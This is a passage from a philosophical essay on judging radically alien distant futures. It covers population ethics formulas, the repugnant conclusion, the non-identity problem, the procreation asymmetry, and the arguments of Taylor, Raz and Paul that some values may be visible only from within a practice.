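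As with the lullaby, though, this dispute matters little to someone who only wants the ranking, because she should include the pen's history in the description either way. The relational objection is therefore serious against judging objects alone, but weaker against judging whole worlds from outside, since a world's complete history already contains every relation among the things in it. A future, however, is only the later part of a world, so a judge who considers it alone leaves out its relations to the past.

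### Two futures with different pasts

Suppose two worlds match atom for atom a million years from now. In both, the same beings sing the same songs and tell the same stories about their ancestors. In one world, those ancestors were humans who argued, changed their minds and slowly evolved into these beings. In the other, humans died out early, and a machine that cared about none of this assembled the whole population an hour earlier, with its memories and archives. A judge who considers only how the worlds are at that moment must rate them equally.

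One difference is that the assembled beings are badly mistaken. A woman there grieves for a father who never lived. Moore would count this against her world, since he held that love or admiration is better when its object is real and worse when the person falsely believes it is real. But he would have to include the past in the whole he was judging, because nothing in the present hour makes her memory false.

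This difference would disappear if both populations had lost their archives and had no beliefs about where they came from. Some people would still prefer the world that grew. Others would reply that history matters only because a thoughtful one makes a world more likely to contain things worth having. On this view, if two worlds are otherwise identical, their histories give no reason to prefer one, just as a baker's skill gives no reason to choose between identical loaves.

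Hänni accepts most of this reply. In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, he writes that people mostly want their own culture, laws and sense of things to guide development because these will get things right, or at least more right than the alternatives would. He also thinks that people care about such guidance for its own sake to some extent. When the two worlds' contents match, only this second concern remains, and a judge can measure how much it matters to her by making the contents unequal. If she holds the purely instrumental view, she adds nothing for a history of growth. If she adds 5 and the assembled world's contents are worth 100, she should choose a grown world with contents worth 96 but not one with contents worth 94.

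The judge's reason for the extra 5 also matters. If she prefers the grown world because its beings descend from people she values, Tucker could call this sentimental value, which humans might feel strongly but which would carry no weight with anyone else. She might instead prefer it because its inhabitants' forebears shaped it by their decisions. This reason is closer to the case of the untouched forest, because an impartial stranger with no fondness for humans could share it.

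### Spacetime blocks

Hänni is suspicious of rating "spacetime blocks", meaning whole universes laid out across space and time. Even a description that includes the whole past would not remove this suspicion, because it is about the judge's own feelings.

Hänni gives the example of someone who wants a family. From inside her life, this may matter more to her than almost anything. Suppose she instead asks how much she wants there to be a spacetime block containing a being of a certain kind who has a family. She feels little about this question, and it confuses her. She doesn't know how that being must be related to her for the choice to concern her, what it means for a block to exist, or whether all possible blocks exist already. Hänni points out that she could have handled the ordinary decision about having a family perfectly well.

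Nagel described a similar loss of feeling when he wrote that his life seemed pointless and his death insignificant from far enough outside, though both seemed enormously important from inside. A viewer of the galaxy-beings might feel indifferent to almost anything presented this way, even her own children, and mistake that indifference for a discovery about the beings' world.

Hänni considers the obvious reply that the spacetime question merely rephrases the ordinary one, so the two ought to get the same answer, and he doesn't reject it. He thinks a person might practise translating her decisions into choices between blocks until her answers became reasonably coherent, but that almost nobody is close to this yet. He advises anyone who isn't there to imagine herself more embedded in the world she is evaluating.

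The reply also leaves open which answer should give way when the two conflict. The woman should probably trust her wish for a family over her indifference to blocks, but a man feuding with his neighbour over a hedge would do better to trust the outside view. A sensible check is to ask what the outside description left out. If it omitted only that the hedge was *his*, caring less is probably an improvement. The phrase "a being who has a family" omits the children's jokes, the bedtime reading and nearly everything else that made the woman want a family, so her indifference is weak evidence about whether having one is worthwhile.

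Hänni suspects that an all-seeing chooser of spacetime blocks would need a kind of ethical thinking unlike any that exists, or perhaps could exist. He finds it easier to imagine a clone who makes a single life choice for a woman, with ordinary information about the decision, and is then deleted. The clone will never meet the woman's children, but she could still choose reasonably well, so living in a future is not always necessary for judging it. However, the clone starts out with the woman's concerns and knows what family life is like, and someone viewing the galaxy-beings today has no comparable advantage.

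The clone example also shows why the two framings might properly give different answers. The clone is choosing *for* the woman, so she can give the woman's wishes special weight. Someone choosing from the point of view of the universe cannot do this, and might judge a block in which a stranger has the family instead to be just as good. The woman can agree with that verdict and still want the family to be hers, and these two answers conflict only if consequentialism is true.

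## Population ethics and the standpoint of the people counted

Population ethics compares worlds that contain different people or different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field judge futures from descriptions with little detail, often just a list of numbers. Each number is a *welfare level*, which measures how well one life goes for the person who lives it. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. Someone could use two such lists to rank two futures a million years away without knowing what anyone in them does.

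### Three formulas

Call the welfare levels in a world w1, w2 and so on up to wn, where n is the number of people who ever live there. Three well-known views turn the list into a value for the world:

- Total view: w1 + w2 + … + wn
- Average view: (w1 + w2 + … + wn) / n
- Critical-level view: (w1 − c) + (w2 − c) + … + (wn − c)

The critical level, c, is a positive number that a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better.

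Future A has 10 billion people at welfare 80, and future B has 1 trillion people at welfare 1, whose lives contain slightly more good than bad. Total welfare is 800 billion in A and 1,000 billion in B, so B is better on the total view. Derek Parfit used the name *repugnant conclusion* for the general result that, however happy a population is, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. *Population Ethics*, an online textbook chapter, points out that nearly everyone accepts some trade of quality for quantity. For example, our world of about 8 billion people seems better than a world with one slightly happier inhabitant. But many people reject the idea that the trade can go on all the way to B.

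On the average view, A is better, with an average welfare of 80 against 1, but a world with a single inhabitant at 81 would be better still. Worse, on this view it can be better to create tormented people than happy ones. If A's people could create either 10 billion more people at welfare 60 or 100 million tormented people at −10, the happy people would lower the average to 70 and the tormented people only to about 79.

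With a critical level of 2, A is worth 780 billion and B is worth −1,000 billion. This avoids the repugnant conclusion here, but it makes B worse than an empty world, although every life in B is good for the person living it. B is also worse than a world of 10 billion people in agony at −80, which is worth −820 billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result, in which adding bad lives is better than adding good ones, the *sadistic conclusion*.

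### What the impossibility theorems show

Perhaps a cleverer formula would avoid all these results. Arrhenius has proved several theorems which show that no formula can do so while also meeting certain conditions that most people find hard to give up. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, mentions a proof by Arrhenius that derives the repugnant conclusion from three such conditions. With invented numbers, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

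1. Start with A's 10 billion people at 80. Raise them all to 81 and add 2 trillion people at 0.5. The original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement.
2. Give everyone 0.95. The original people lose a great deal, but the 2 trillion worst-off people gain, inequality disappears, and the total rises from 1,810 billion to about 1,910 billion. This looks like no change for the worse.
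3. Raise everyone to 1. Everybody gains and nobody is unequal, so this is surely better.

The result is 2.01 trillion people at welfare 1. If each step is acceptable, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, this world is better than A. Someone who finds that repugnant has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over. Arrhenius's other theorems replace conditions like these with weaker ones that are even harder to reject. Budolfson and Spears (2022) say in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have proved that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving something up.

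Someone who met A's people would still face the same three steps, because nothing she learned from them would make inconsistent conditions consistent. So the theorems don't support the claim that engagement is necessary. They do show that people who know everyone's welfare level could still disagree, possibly permanently, about which world is better.

Sometimes this disagreement makes little practical difference. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue that people may already know enough to choose good climate policies without settling population ethics. Similarly, if A had 10 billion people at 80 and B had the same number at 40, all three formulas would rank A higher. They rank the original A and B differently because B has far more people, with far worse lives.

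### Who sets the zero?

So far the numbers 80 and 1 have been assumed. For a real future, somebody would have to measure them, and an outsider might put the zero point in the wrong place.

Suppose she sets the neutral level 2 units too low. She then treats a life that is slightly bad for the person living it as neutral, and all her readings are 2 units too high. A's people are really at 78 and B's at −1.

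| Formula | Future A | Future B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, as the outsider measures it | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | B |
| Total, with the zero corrected | 780 billion | −1,000 billion | A |
| Critical level of 2, with her uncorrected readings | 780 billion | −1,000 billion | A |
| Average, as the outsider measures it | 80 | 1 | A |

The second and third rows match because both calculations subtract 2 from each person's number, but the rows describe different situations. On the critical-level view, B's inhabitants can be right to be glad they exist, even though their existence makes the world worse. If the outsider has misplaced the zero, the lives of B's inhabitants are bad for *them*, and the future she ranked first contains a trillion people who would have been better off in a dreamless sleep.

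A much smaller mistake would also have reversed the ranking, because A's true total is higher if the zero is more than about 0.2 units too low. Random errors about individual lives mostly cancel out across a trillion people, but a misplaced zero adds the same error to every life. An error of 2 units adds 20 billion to A's total and 2,000 billion to B's.

The average view avoids this problem, since moving the zero lowers both averages equally. But it still requires a common scale for the inhabitants of A and B, who might differ from each other as much as they differ from people today.

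Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, follows Parfit in treating a life as "worth not living" if it is worse than a life spent in a permanent coma. The outsider could use this comparison to find the right zero, though she would still have to know what the life being judged is like. A life of agony would clearly fall below zero, but B's inhabitants live close to zero. Whether one of them is at 1 or −1 might depend on how a mild ache compares with a mild interest in tending a garden, and the outsider may not know what the gardening is like or what the being gets out of it.

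What she needs to learn also depends on what welfare is. A hedonist has to find out how the inhabitants feel. Someone who thinks real achievement makes a life go better also has to find out whether beings who slide tokens across a grid are proving theorems or copying their parents.

Population ethics formulas take welfare levels as inputs, so they don't show that anyone can judge a future without engaging with its inhabitants. Measuring those levels may itself require engagement. This question matters most for huge populations with welfare near zero, where the total is most sensitive to measurement errors. The inhabitants' own reports might help with the measurement, though how far to trust them is a separate question.

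### Worse for whom?

Some philosophers object to the total view because it treats people as containers for welfare, so that it hardly matters whose welfare it is. They prefer to start from the people themselves. The *person-affecting restriction* is the principle that one world can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. This fits many everyday cases. For example, a flood makes things worse because it is worse for the people whose houses it damages.

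But the restriction faces Parfit's *non-identity problem* when a choice affects who will exist. In Frick's example, a woman can create X, who would have a moderately happy life, or a different person, Y, who would have a very happy life. Creating Y would require no sacrifice from her, and almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to do so. Yet creating X instead would not be worse for X, who would otherwise never have existed, or for Y, who would not exist.

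Cases like this are typical of the distant future. A new railway changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after enough generations everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Over a million years, almost any choice large enough to decide between A and B would probably leave the two futures with no inhabitants in common. If neither future can be worse for anyone than the other, then under the restriction neither can be worse at all, even though A's people live at 80 and B's at 1.

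A defender of the restriction could avoid this problem by holding that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Spencer accepts this. An actual person can prefer a world in which she never exists, although she has no preferences in that world, and Spencer thinks her interests can likewise favor such a world. Others find the comparison incoherent. If existing is better for someone, never existing should be worse for her, but if she never exists, there is nobody for it to be worse for. Frick illustrates this with a Yiddish joke in which one man says life is so terrible that it would be better never to have been born, and another replies that not one in ten thousand is so lucky.

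### Making happy people

Jan Narveson's slogan is that people should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson (1967) with first formulating the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be happy. "Happy" here means only that the life is worth living.

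The asymmetry is very intuitive. Frick quotes the economist and philosopher John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it attractive. Broome notes that when governments estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people saved but ignore the descendants those people will have. If the descendants' welfare counted, it would usually far outweigh the welfare of the people saved.

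Defenders of the total view ask why a benefit should stop mattering when someone receives it by being created. Saving a baby is good partly because it gives her decades of good life, and creating a baby does the same. McMahan (2012) argues in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* that causing someone to exist with a good life benefits her in a noncomparative way. Her life is good for her, even though she would not have been worse off without it, and McMahan thinks this gives others a moral reason to create her. Chappell (2021) also accepts a reason to create good lives in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, and attributes the opposite intuition to a modest and reasonable partiality towards people who already exist.

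The total view's defenders can also apply the asymmetry to whole futures. If each miserable life makes the world worse, and happy lives never make it better, then a future with a trillion happy people and one miserable person is worse than an empty one. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses *antinatalism* for the view that human extinction is better than long survival, even if the later people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. Narveson's slogan doesn't imply antinatalism, because it implies that adding happy people is neutral rather than bad. But every realistic long future contains some misery, so a defender of the asymmetry needs another reason to want a long future. Frick offers one later in his dissertation, arguing that humanity may have value for its own sake, apart from the welfare of its members.

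### People who never exist

Narveson seems to have thought that only actual people count, meaning everyone who ever lives given what the agent does. This could explain the asymmetry. A miserable child she creates is actual and suffers, but if she declines to create a happy child, no such child is ever actual, so nobody has lost anything.

This view, *moral actualism*, has odd results when every option creates somebody. Suppose someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If she creates J, only J counts, and it would have been better for J if she had created K. If she creates K, only K counts, and she should have created J. Whichever person she creates, she should have created the other, although creating J is obviously the lesser evil.

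Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, argues against actualism. By Hare's summary, what matters is sometimes how another person, who may never exist, would have fared in your place, rather than how you would have fared. A head teacher who hires better staff "for next year's pupils" may be thinking in a similar way. Even if the change attracts different families, so that no particular child gains, next year's pupils will be better taught than whichever pupils the school would otherwise have had.

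Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, in which "next year's pupils" means whoever fits the description, while on the *de re* reading it means particular children. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* (Kahn 2025) mentions the objection that some versions of the non-identity problem confuse the two. On a *de dicto* reading, the inhabitants of the distant future are better off in A than in B, even though no individual appears in both.

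This gives a sensible verdict on the choice between X and Y, but it ignores how many people there are, and a defender of the total view will object to that. "The inhabitants" are better off at 80 than at 1 whether there are ten of them or a trillion, which looks a lot like the average view. Hare's argument also takes into account people who never exist. If Y's missed happiness can count against creating X, the defender will ask why it shouldn't also count against creating nobody.

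Spencer tries to rescue actualism by changing it. In his example, people are deciding whether to create Joy, who would certainly be happy. If they create her, they were obligated to, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. If they don't, there is no Joy to consider and they have done nothing wrong. They can never violate the obligation, because they have it only if they create her. Spencer keeps this result. But if the choice is between creating a miserable person and creating nobody, he holds that creating the person is impermissible, whatever they choose. He also thinks that people who created Joy should later be glad they did, while people who didn't should feel more or less ambivalent.

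Something similar may hold for a whole future. Its happy inhabitants could be right that creating them was better, while people who chose not to create them could be right that they did nothing wrong. These verdicts differ only because different people exist, whereas Hänni's two thinkers disagree about a world because they developed differently.

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a button that would create Eve, whose life would contain 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve has no point of view from which to object, and there can be no "ghostly" complaints from any other happy person who is never created. Ingmar Persson disagrees. He holds that never existing is worse for merely possible people than a good life would be. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* argues that his premises are false and that his conclusion doesn't follow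 from them anyway.

A defender of the total view doesn't need Persson's claim. She can agree that people who never exist cannot complain and still think that something valuable is missing, because the lack of a complaint shows only that nobody is there to make one. She and Pummer disagree about whether a loss of value has to be a loss *to* someone, and learning more about the inhabitants of either future would not settle that.

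### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks philosophers have argued too much about *whose* welfare matters and too little about *how* it matters. On the total view, welfare is something to promote, and creating people with good lives can promote it just as well as improving the lives of existing people. Frick thinks this gets the explanation backwards. He holds that people's welfare matters because people matter, so reasons to benefit someone depend on her existence.

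He compares creating people with making promises. You have a reason not to promise to walk a neighbour's dog if you know that you can't do it, but you have no reason to make promises just because you could keep them. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to attempt Everest, but having a working mask doesn't give a climber a reason to go.

Frick's principle for creating people has the same form: there is a moral reason to (if you create a person, make sure that her life is at least worth living). The brackets show that the reason applies to the whole conditional, so you can comply either by giving the person a good life or by not creating her. If a good life is impossible for her, you can comply only by not creating her, so you have a reason not to create her. If a good life is possible, you can comply either way, and the principle gives you no reason to create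 her.

A further principle covers the choice between X and Y. *If* the woman is going to create someone, she has a reason to create the person whose life will go better, but this doesn't give her a reason to create Y rather than nobody. Frick states the principle for a single new person, but a natural extension would favour A over B if one of them has to come about, and would give no reason to bring about either otherwise.

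*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) is critical of this account but finds it more plausible than earlier ones. Defenders of the total view mostly attack its starting point. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern persons. One can raise a similar worry without this terminology. Parents may want to give a child a good life entirely for the child's sake, and whether they have any reason to bring a child into being is a further question. Frick's claim that welfare matters because people matter is an attractive answer to the charge of treating people as containers, but it doesn't obviously rule out a reason to create them.

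The promise analogy is also weakest at the crucial point. Keeping a promise seems to have little worth beyond honouring the claim that the promise created, whereas a good day seems well worth having to the person who has it. Frick can answer that a good day is worth having only *to* somebody, and that person has to exist first. By this point both sides are close to repeating their premises, and Frick admits he has no knock-down argument against the total view.

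### A hearing for possible people

Lukas Gloor's *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Frick's idea that value is conditional but doesn't defend the asymmetry as the one correct view. Gloor also draws on the philosopher David Heyd, who asks whether the creation that God found "very good" was good for God, good for the humans in it, or good simply. Gloor thinks the third option is empty. In his view, things are good because of somebody's interests or goals, which are not yet fixed when people decide whom to create.

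This leaves two perspectives: that of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone does, who have wishes about the future, and that of possible people, who would have wishes if someone created them. Gloor thinks that no objective rule combines the two, so he separates a *minimal morality* of not being a jerk, which binds everyone, from an *ambitious morality* for people who want to do the most altruistic thing. He compares ambitious morality to athletic fitness, which means different things to a sprinter and a marathon runner. Similarly, an altruist could reasonably concentrate on existing people, on creating happy people, or on preventing unhappy people from coming into existence.

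Gloor imagines a court hearing to work out what creators owe to those they might create. Possible people can make *complaints*, which even a creator with no special altruism must answer, and *appeals*, which only an altruist has reason to grant. Minds have a complaint if they regret being born, or if their creator gave them poor circumstances when much better ones were easy to provide. One possible person might appeal for the best chance of a happy existence and accept some risk of a bad one, while another might appeal for the lowest risk of a bad life and not mind never existing.

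On this approach, the comparison between A and B depends on whether A already exists. If it does, and someone proposes to turn it into B, minimal morality forbids this unless enough of A's people agree. If settlers are deciding which of the two to found in an empty galaxy, Gloor thinks altruists can reasonably disagree. He admits that his framework does not solve the non-identity problem, since it is unclear who could complain at the hearing when a creator makes a person with a mediocre life instead of a different person with a great one.

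Defenders of the total view find this too permissive. Gloor quotes a utilitarian website whose writers ask how a universe of flourishing lives could fail to be better than "a barren rock". They would not accept that this is a matter of taste, like preferring sprints to marathons. Defenders of the total view can also object to giving complaints more authority than appeals. Someone who never exists cannot complain, so leaving the galaxy empty never violates minimal morality towards possible people, however much the first possible person would have loved to live there. Gloor replies that giving this appeal equal weight is one reasonable way to be ambitious, but is not compulsory.

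One reader of the post objected that a person could call her axiology her own and still apply it to others regardless of what they want, for example by counting only pleasure in the lives of people who care more about other things. Gloor agreed that his framework allows this, and said that "population ethics without an *objective* axiology" would have been a more accurate title. So an approach that begins from people's interests and goals can still let an outsider decide what makes their lives good.

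The judge at the hearing makes up the inhabitants' answers as well as the questions, so asking them what they want only resembles engagement. Gloor acknowledges that nobody can talk to people who don't exist yet. He imagines that they have come into existence and asks them how their lives compare with never having been born, and he accepts that this is very subjective. If the judge imagines a galaxy-being with her own fear of solitude, it may complain about a life that a real one would enjoy.

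Considering people's own standpoint does not always mean deferring to it. Gloor thinks that creators must not make minds destined for constant misery, even if they also give those minds a strict preference for existing. Applying this rule requires that someone other than the mind itself be able to tell that its life is miserable.

Frick needs such a judgement too. He deliberately leaves open what makes a life worth living, and his principle works with any account. It gives no reason against creating B's trillion people if they are at welfare 1, but a strong reason against creating each of them if they are at −1. The outsider who set the zero 2 units too low would therefore mislead Frick as badly as she would mislead a defender of the total view.

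## Values that may be visible only from within

The outsider who misplaced the zero could not tell whether a life of mild aches and a mild interest in gardening was worth living. A longer description of the garden might not have helped her if she had never cared about one and didn't know what to look for. Three philosophers explain why she may struggle, though not all of them think she would have to take part in the life she is judging. Charles Taylor argues that judging a foreign culture takes study that changes the judge's own standards. Joseph Raz argues that some values exist only because people have sustained practices such as opera. L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what having a child is like before having one.

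### Learning new standards

Taylor's raga listener had to develop new standards before she could hear what was good in the music. Taylor applies the same idea to whole cultures in *The Politics of Recognition*. He argues that people cannot seriously judge a culture's worth until studying it has changed their standards. Until then, they can only measure it against what they already admire. His example is a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow, that we will be glad to read the Zulu Tolstoy when he comes along. The speaker assumes that excellence takes a form he already knows, and that the Zulus have not yet produced any.

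Taylor thinks hasty praise makes the same mistake. People who call a culture splendid before studying it are praising it for being like their own. If today's viewer admires the galaxy-beings because they still do research and make friends, she may be right about those things, but she has found only the part of their world that resembles hers.

Taylor thinks people do owe other cultures a *presumption of worth*, a starting hypothesis that any human culture that has animated a whole society for a considerable time has something important to offer everyone. It doesn't cover brief phases of a culture or small circles within a society, and it doesn't imply that all of a culture's art forms are good. A student then has to confirm the hypothesis by studying the culture, and may begin with only a very vague idea of what the culture will contribute.

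Taylor mentions that the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder made such a presumption because he thought divine providence intended the variety of cultures. Without relying on providence, Taylor argues that a culture that has given meaning to the lives of many people, with different characters and temperaments, over a long period almost certainly contains something admirable, perhaps alongside much that people should reject. He thinks it would be arrogant to rule this out in advance.

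This is a sensible argument for a modest conclusion. A slaveholding society may have produced wonderful poetry, and the presumption that it contained something of value would then be correct, even though the society was terrible. People's admiration for their society is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they did not form their opinions independently. Most learned what to admire from their parents, and some stayed only because they had nowhere else to go.

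In another essay, "Understanding and Ethnocentricity", Taylor argues that a judge who changes her standards need not end up agreeing with the insiders. Outsiders who described a culture purely in its own terms could never find it mistaken, so he thinks they need a "language of perspicuous contrast", in which they can describe both ways of life as alternatives. For example, observers of a rain ritual may argue about whether it is failed technology or a symbolic expression of hope. Taylor suspects that both sides assume a modern separation between controlling nature and finding meaning in it. An observer who notices this separation can ask what people gained and lost by making it, and still conclude that the ritual doesn't bring rain.

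In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that to compare two moral traditions, a person must learn the rival tradition's language as a "second first language", as a child would, instead of matching its words to ones she already knows. He thinks only someone fluent in both languages can notice what doesn't translate.

MacIntyre also helps with a problem for Taylor. If studying a culture changes a judge's standards, she needs some reason to think that they have improved. In an essay on interpretation, Taylor himself asks what can be done about someone who doesn't "see" that a reading is adequate. MacIntyre describes a case in which the doubter has a reason to change her mind. Her own tradition has failed for generations to solve a problem that, by its own standards, it ought to be able to solve. She then learns a rival tradition that solves the problem and explains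 why her own failed. She would have recognised this as a reason to change her mind even before she studied the rival. But this works only where two traditions share a problem, and a Viennese pianist and a Blackfoot singer may not share one about music.

### Opera and the people who sustain it

Opera did not exist in 1500, so nobody then was failing to appreciate it. Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, argues that the excellence specific to opera did not exist then either. His "special social dependence thesis" is that some values exist only if people have, or once had, a social practice that sustains them. For opera, that practice includes training singers, attending performances, listening to recordings and arguing about them.

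People sustain a value, in Raz's sense, if they act roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they believe acting this way is worthwhile. They can misunderstand the value or mistake it for another, but they must see some point in what they do. The copyists who slide tokens without caring whether the sliding ever stops would therefore not be sustaining any value.

Raz argues that part of understanding the concept of opera is knowing what makes an opera good, such as words and music that enrich each other. If this standard is part of what opera is, then the people who created opera also created the standard. Raz finds it odd to say that Joseph Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered an excellence that nobody had noticed before.

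Nobody in 1500 could have judged an opera, even if the excellence of opera already existed and people merely lacked access to it. Raz accepts something like this possibility for mountains, which were beautiful before anyone had the concepts to appreciate them. The idea is less natural for opera, but a determined believer in timeless values can still hold it.

Raz thinks that once a value exists, it applies everywhere, including places where nobody recognises it, so he is not a relativist. He also doesn't treat insiders as the final authority on whether their practice is any good. People can build an elaborate practice around something worthless, as the astrologers at the lit grid did, and outsiders may use any argument or information they have to show this.

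He doesn't require the judge to join in, either. He thinks people can know a value from records alone, even after its practice has died out, as they know the excellence of Greek tragedy. But he also thinks that judging such values well depends on knowledge that people can't fully put into words. A good judge of wine, for example, weighs so many things against each other that she couldn't write out a procedure for choosing a bottle. People pass on this sort of knowledge through personal contact, so later readers might know of a value from archives but judge it badly.

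A judge also needs to know what kind of thing she is looking at. Raz points out that the features that make a church a good Byzantine one would make it a bad Gothic one, and that people can still call a Byzantine church and a Gothic church both good without contradicting themselves. A visitor who takes the mathematicians' token-sliding for a dance will find it slow and repetitive. If she learns that it is a proof, she may find the same movements elegant. She has to learn the standards for proofs, but she doesn't have to slide any tokens herself.

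Learning the standards won't always produce a single verdict. Two pianists may interpret the same Schubert sonata very differently and equally well. Raz thinks something similar happens when people disagree about what makes a good novel or a good friendship. If their practice leaves the standard vague, incompatible accounts of it can both be right, and there is no further fact to discover. He doesn't extend this to every disagreement. For example, he takes it as known that Tolstoy is a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell.

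### Respecting a value without sharing it

In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz distinguishes respecting something valuable from engaging with it. Engaging with opera means singing it, staging it or listening to it, so Raz's sense of "engaging" is closest to learning a practice. Everyone must respect what is valuable, but people may choose which valuable things to engage with. Someone who hates opera may stay at home, but it would be wrong for her to burn the last surviving scores.

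This allows a more moderate reaction to the galaxy-beings. Hänni's solitary thinker might not want to share their projects but still accept that the projects are worth something and that nobody should destroy them. She would be wrong only if she treated her lack of interest as proof that the projects were worthless.

Raz also doubts that people can always add up such goods. He imagines a choice between a performance of Janáček's opera *Jenůfa*, a new book by the philosopher Gerry Cohen and a dance party. One of these might be the best way to spend the evening, but he doesn't think it makes sense to ask which would produce the most value. An axiology that gives each life a welfare level has to combine many such evenings into one number. Raz is more comfortable with counting across people, and accepts that it is better to give the same benefit to two people than to one. His doubt therefore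 applies more to assigning a number to each of the trillion people in future B than to adding those numbers up.

### Practices that do not exist yet

Suppose that in half a million years the galaxy-beings will invent an art of timing the orbits of small moons. If Raz is right, excellence in this art doesn't exist today, so a viewer who can't imagine it isn't overlooking anything that already exists. But the beings' future is no less valuable for that, because the excellence will exist once they practise the art, and someone ranking whole worlds has to count what is in them at every date.

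Raz sometimes seems to want the stronger claim that even socially dependent values could have appeared at any time, because the social conditions for them could have arisen at any time. Harcourt (2002), in a review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, thinks this reasoning is invalid. A seedling could become a tree, and a tree could hold a treehouse, but it doesn't follow that the seedling could hold one. Harcourt's own example is English-language films in the Bollywood style, which have some merits that were impossible before the right social conditions came about. He adds that these merits can still make any film that has them better. The art of timing moons can likewise be good wherever it occurs, even if it can't occur yet.

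People today can know something about such an art through more general values. Raz thinks that general values such as beauty and friendship can take forms nobody yet knows. A musician in 1500 could have learned from songs and church music that words and melody sometimes improve each other, and guessed that later people would find new ways to combine them. But he couldn't have guessed what a good opera would be like. Raz holds that a specific value is often a particular mixture of more general ones, and someone can know the general values without knowing what the mixture will be like.

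For the same reason, new goods are hard to create by design. Raz observes that revolutionary visions seldom come true, because new practices take shape through countless repeated actions and usually turn out differently from what was intended. The Florentines who composed the first operas around 1600 were trying to revive Greek tragedy. Anyone who plans the arts of the distant future in detail will probably be at least as far off.

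Some values don't depend on practices. Raz lists the pleasure of pure sensation, the beauty of nature, freedom and justice as conditions in which people live, and the value of people themselves. An outsider can therefore ask whether the galaxy-beings are free without knowing anything about their art. But Raz thinks sensations and the enjoyment of nature give meaning to a life only when they become part of something cultural. If so, an outsider who considers only these values will miss much of what makes the inhabitants' lives worth living.

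### A decision with a missing number

Paul's argument concerns someone who can join the unfamiliar way of life but has to decide beforehand. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it is not rational to choose whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like, whichever option a person picks. She holds that becoming a parent is *epistemically transformative*, meaning that nobody can know what it is like before it happens to them. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends the argument to many other decisions and adds that such experiences can change what a person cares about.

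Standard decision theory tells a person to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a woman knows that she has an 80% chance of being able to conceive. With invented values, her decision looks like this:

| Option | Able to conceive (80%) | Unable to conceive (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Try for a child | ? | 40 |
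| Do not try | 50 | 50 |

Not trying is worth 50. If the missing number is x, trying is worth 0.8x + 8, so she should try if x is more than 52.5. But if Paul is right, she can't find out what x is by imagining it.

The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew replies that she can treat x like any other fact she doesn't know. She might think there is a 50% chance that x is 90, a 30% chance that it is 50 and a 20% chance that it is 10. Its expected value is then 45 + 15 + 2 = 62, which makes trying worth 57.6, so she should try. This is a reasonable choice even though she doesn't know which of the three numbers is correct.

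The calculation is reliable only if the probabilities are. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can get them from similar experiences they have already had. A woman who has looked after her nephews and loved a difficult dog knows partly what parenthood is like, and the paper argues that such knowledge is often enough to estimate rationally how desirable an experience would be.

*How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) replies instead that how an experience feels depends on what happens and on what the person is like, and that she can find out about both beforehand. This may be true but not help her much. Someone could know the chemistry of an unfamiliar fruit and a good deal about her own tongue and still be unable to work out the fruit's taste. She would do better to ask people with similar tastes who had eaten it.

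Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson also think that people facing transformative choices can have reasonable expectations under uncertainty. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), they note that Paul concludes only that such choices can't be rational on what she sees as our culture's model of rational choice. This weakens the disagreement, because a woman who consults surveys of parents is no longer choosing by imagining what parenthood would be like for her, and Paul can accept that her choice is rational. Paul's warning about imagination is therefore better supported than the claim that nobody can assign a value to what she hasn't lived through.

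Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds an important grain of truth in Paul's approach for a narrow class of choices, such as safely trying a new taste when no important objective values are at stake. Having a child falls outside this class because the child's welfare matters regardless of how parenthood feels to the parent. A choice between two futures with billions of inhabitants falls even further outside it.

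A choice can also change what a person cares about, which raises a separate difficulty. The woman might value a parent's life at 40 now and at 90 once she is a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of the values she has at different times. Equal weights would give 65. But if a person would come to love almost anything she chose, choosing an option would itself raise that option's average, so the weights need to be justified.

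### Mill's judges and the bullfighter's apprentice

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) contains a well-known test for comparing two pleasures. The more desirable pleasure is the one decidedly preferred by all or almost all of those who have experienced both, as long as they don't prefer it because they feel morally obliged to. These judges must also be able to enjoy both pleasures. A satisfied pig can't compare its life with Socrates's because it knows only its own.

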